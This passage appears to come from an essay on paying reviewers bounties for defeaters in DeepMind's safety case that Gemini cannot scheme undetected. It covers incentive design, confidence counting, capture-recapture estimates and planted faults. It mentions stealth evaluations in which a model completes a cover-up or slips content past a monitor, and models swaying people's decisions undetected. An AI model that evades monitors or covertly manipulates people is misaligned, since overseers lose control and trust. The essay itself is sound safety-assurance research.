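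A disagreement about how to read the argument could change several ratings at once. In its diagram, DeepMind claims only that Gemini lacks at least one of the two abilities, but it offered evidence that Gemini lacks both. A lenient adjudicator could reason that if stealth turned out to be unnecessary for harm, the lack of awareness would still support the conclusion. Six of the seventeen merged findings attack the need for only one of the abilities, and these would then fall from High to Medium, cutting the total from $60,200 to $36,200. The reviewers would presumably object that the evidence about awareness is too weak to support the conclusion on its own, and they would have a point. An adjudicator should settle this sort of question before rating anything, so that the two sides don't repeat the argument for each affected finding.

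Rating defeaters one at a time also misses their combined effect. The doubt that the stealth tests are too specific and the complaint that the awareness tests are nearly all alike are each rated Medium because the other set of tests still supports the conclusion. If an adjudicator upholds both, neither set gives the conclusion much support, and the pair deserves a High rating. Priced separately, they earn $2,000 instead of $5,000. A scheme that collects findings in rounds could rate the two together at the end of the round and divide the extra $3,000 between the finders.

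### Work that would earn nothing

The reviewers would have earned nothing for their diagram of the system, or for their analysis of how harm could come about, except where that analysis led to a defeater. They also assessed how critical the safety case was, using three factors that car makers use: how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it, and whether anyone could control it once it began. They concluded that the case needed very rigorous support. A reviewer has to know this before deciding how strict to be, but it would have earned nothing either, because it isn't a defeater.

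Paying per defeater also gives reviewers little reason to ask about scope. DeepMind said that its case covered "internal deployment", and the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. A reviewer would earn nothing for getting a clear answer, which might remove a finding, and would earn more by leaving the phrase vague and attacking its broadest reading.

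The scheme would also pay nothing for confirming that part of an argument is sound. The reviewers judged that two of the five stealth tests provided real evidence. In one, the model has to complete a cover-up from start to finish, and in the other it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor misses it. A model with robust stealth should have done better on both than Gemini did. Anyone deciding how far to trust the safety case would want to know that, probably more than they would want to know that the pass mark is arbitrary, a finding that earns $200.

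Some criticism would go unpaid because it isn't in the list. In one of the counter-cases, the reviewers point out that models in DeepMind's own tests swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. That is a good reason to doubt human oversight, but it isn't among the twenty entries. Reviewers working for money would have remembered to submit it, so the totals above are probably somewhat low.

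### A fixed fee or a bonus

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of the results. If the tasks compete for the worker's time and attention, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. One of their examples is a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores, who may neglect whatever the test leaves out. When the unmeasured work is important enough, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly. This result assumes that the worker will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which seems fair for safety reviewers, many of whom care about the subject.

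Under the strictest rule, DeepMind's reviewers would have earned an average of $50 an hour. But they would have been paid only for defeaters, so an hour spent searching for them would have earned more than $50, and an hour spent on the system diagram would have earned nothing. Some people would still have drawn the diagram because it helped them find defeaters, but hardly anyone would have spent a week confirming that two tests were sound.

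A contract can combine a fixed fee with a smaller bonus for each finding. Suppose one team gets a fixed $96,000, and another gets $80,000 plus half the listed price of each finding. If both produce the nine findings that the strictest rule would pay for, the second team earns $96,100, about the same as the first. But if the safety case has no faults, the second team earns $16,000 less than the first for equally careful work. The second team therefore has a financial incentive to find faults, and good reviewers would prefer to examine faulty safety cases.

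A fixed fee has problems too, because a team that earns $96,000 whatever it finds can skim the documents. If the developer chooses the team, a lenient report may also help the team win its next contract. A bonus gives the team some reason to look harder and to report defeaters its client won't like. Finding the right size for the bonus would take an experiment, and nobody seems to have run one on safety cases.

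Holmström and Milgrom also found that an employer does better to put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, so that strong incentives for the first don't distort work on the second. For a safety case, this would mean paying a small team a fixed fee to model the system, settle the scope and report on every node, including the sound ones. Other reviewers could then use the team's diagram to look for defeaters at the listed prices. At the figures above, the team and the bounty together would cost around $130,000, or more if the bounty drew many claims that needed judging.

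### Counting eliminated doubts

Suppose a developer has offered rewards for three months and paid for two minor findings. It will probably want to present this as evidence that its safety case is good. It could do so by counting the doubts that people have raised and it has answered.

Goodenough and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind. Confidence in a claim is i/n, where n is the number of reasons identified for doubting it and i is the number eliminated. They call this a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon, and it isn't the chance that the claim is true. They don't simplify 2/4 to 1/2, because 2/4 means that two doubts remain and 1/2 means that one does.

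The example is a small program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an egregious error, meaning one that makes the program fail every time the block runs. A single successful test runs three of the blocks.

1. Each block could contain such an error, which gives four rebutting defeaters. The test eliminates three, so the score is 3/4.
2. The inference from the test to the claim could be invalid. It turns out to be true by definition, so the score is 1/1.
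3. The evidence could be wrong in three ways. The check that declared the test a success may be unreliable, the results may belong to another version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran may be mistaken. Nobody has looked into these, so the score is 0/3.
4. No doubt appears twice, so the scores combine to 4/8.

The measure is appealing because it reflects what a test has taught us. If one block in a thousand has an egregious error, the chance that all four are sound is already 99.6% before the test, and a successful test raises it only to 99.9%. The same test raises the count of rebutting defeaters from 0/4 to 3/4.

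But the count depends on how the engineer wrote the argument. Goodenough and colleagues point out that the same program has two possible paths, and the test covers one. An engineer who argues by paths instead of blocks gets 1/2 from the same test instead of 3/4, although one doubt remains either way. They also acknowledge that some defeaters are more likely than others, and that anyone combining scores has to remove duplicates.

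Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, objects to the arithmetic itself. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who formalised these probabilities, meant them as ranks. In Cohen's system, scientists in a field order their tests by how well the tests expose false hypotheses, and each test includes all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes the third test has therefore passed the first two and ranks above one that failed at the second. The ranks don't show how much better it is, and adding them makes no more sense than adding two runners' finishing positions. Goodenough and colleagues kept the numbers without the ordering. Graydon accepts that their count may be useful, but wants it renamed and its validity studied.

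Counts are also easy to manipulate. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people can raise the number of resolved defeaters by adding trivially different ones. DeepMind's case would score 0/20 on the reviewers' list, since DeepMind hadn't properly answered any of the defeaters. If it had added 80 easy defeaters and answered them all, the score would have been 80/100, with the original 20 still unresolved. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards. Engineers judge a hazard analysis by the record of its method, the reasons for using that method and the care people took, rather than by the number of hazards found.

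Two of the original proposers have since used words instead of numbers. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, rate confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high, and ask engineers to explain each rating. For example, inspecting and testing a sorting routine gives moderate confidence that it has no defects, and adding a formal proof gives high confidence. They also observe that listing doubts only shifts the question from whether the argument is complete to whether the list is. An earlier guide to the method, which Graydon quotes, gave the better advice to look at how many doubts remain rather than at the fraction eliminated, but that count still includes only the doubts somebody thought of.

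### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists can estimate how many animals they haven't seen. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch more. If few fish in the second catch have marks, the lake must hold many fish. Software engineers have applied this method, called capture-recapture, to the defects that inspectors find in documents.

Suppose two reviewers work independently on a safety case. One finds 12 defeaters and the other finds 10, including 4 of the first reviewer's. The second reviewer has found a third of the first one's defeaters. If that reviewer is equally good at finding all the others, then 10 is about a third of the total, which must be about 30. In symbols, the estimate is

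n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30,

where m is the number in common. The two have found 18 different defeaters between them, so about 12 remain. A variant for small samples, Chapman's formula, gives (13 × 11 / 5) − 1, or 27.6.

The estimate depends heavily on m, the number of defeaters in common. If m were 3 the estimate would be 40, and if it were 6 the estimate would be 20. An adjudicator who is strict about what counts as the same defeater would therefore produce an estimate twice as high as a generous one would. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that the method needs separate counts of the defects that only the first inspector found, only the second found, and both found. A scheme that discards duplicates without recording them therefore can't use the method.

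Stephen Eick and colleagues introduced capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), they applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs, but couldn't check the estimates at the time because nobody knew the true number of defects. Lionel Briand and colleagues later ran a better test. They took four requirements documents, put back between 15 and 29 defects that people had originally made or discovered later, and had professionals inspect the documents. With too few inspectors, none of the models they tried was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. It also reports that the main alternative, which extrapolates from a curve fitted to the defects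 found, was less accurate. So capture-recapture seems to be the best available method of its kind, but two reviewers aren't enough for it.

The simplest model assumes that all defects are equally easy to find and all inspectors equally able. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses the method to predict how many bugs a crowd of testers has yet to find. It describes three other models, which let defects vary in difficulty, inspectors vary in ability, or both. Of the three estimators it lists as most effective in software engineering, two allow some defects to be harder to find than others.

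Some defeaters are hard for every reviewer to find. Suppose a safety case has 40 defeaters, 20 obvious and 20 obscure, and each of two reviewers has a 50% chance of finding any obvious one and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each reviewer finds 12, and they have 5.2 in common, nearly all of them obvious. The simple formula gives (12 × 12)/5.2, or about 28, which is 12 too few. If the reviewers had no chance of finding the obscure ones, the estimate would be 20, and no one could tell from the data that any were missing. A better model can correct for defeaters that are hard to find, but not for those that no reviewer could find.

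DeepMind's reviewers would have had this problem. They were likely to notice the same things, because they had all studied the same method for building safety cases the week before they first read DeepMind's. The problem would be worse for reviewers who rely on the same AI model. The DeepMind reviewers' first reading, when all six wrote down their doubts separately, would have been the right time to collect data for an estimate, but they haven't published their individual notes. The list of twenty can't be used for an estimate, because its two compilers worked on different branches of the argument.

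Dividing the work in that way produces the opposite error. If two reviewers examine different branches and find no defeaters in common, the simple formula divides by zero, and Chapman's gives 142 for reviewers who find 12 and 10. A payment scheme would encourage this division, since reviewers who expect to share the fee for a duplicate will look where others aren't looking. To get a usable estimate, the scheme would have to pay at least four people to review the whole case separately, and pay them in full for duplicates. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies this kind of estimate to incomplete records of what AI agents did.

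### Why nobody claimed the reward

If nobody submits a defeater, there is no overlap to measure. The safety case may be sound, or reviewers may have had too little reason or opportunity to find its faults.

The more likely reviewers are to find and report a serious fault, the more reassuring it is when they report none. Suppose that before the scheme opens, a regulator thinks a safety case has a 50% chance of having a serious fault. If reviewers would find and report such a fault 90% of the time, then hearing of none lowers that probability to 9%. If they would do so only 20% of the time, it lowers the probability only to 44%.

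Low prices are one reason that chance might be small. If reviewing paid $50 for an hour of work worth $150, most professionals would do something else, and their absence would not be evidence for or against the safety case. Poor access is another reason, and higher prices can't fix it. DeepMind's reviewers had only published material, so none of the twenty defeaters is based on a private record.

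The length of the review also matters. Even after three months, DeepMind's reviewers had not developed some significant points. One was that the case considers whether the model can scheme but not whether it is inclined to. Another was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. Reviewers given only two weeks might well have missed both. Reviewers may also stay silent because they distrust the adjudicator, won't sign a non-disclosure agreement, or assume that an AI model has already found whatever they would find.

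A developer that wants to cite a scheme with few or no payouts as evidence for its safety argument should publish how many people took part, how long they spent, which records they saw and which parts of the argument they examined. Without those figures, an unclaimed reward of $20,000 does not show that the argument is sound.

The adjudicator could also measure reviewers' chance of success directly by planting faults, as Briand and colleagues did. The adjudicator would add, say, ten known defeaters to the reviewers' copy of the safety case, pay for them like any others, and remove them afterwards. If reviewers found only two of the ten, their failure to report other defeaters would be weak evidence that none exist. Finding nine would be more reassuring, but probably less than it sounds, because people can only plant the kinds of faults they have thought of, and reviewers are likely to think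 of those too.
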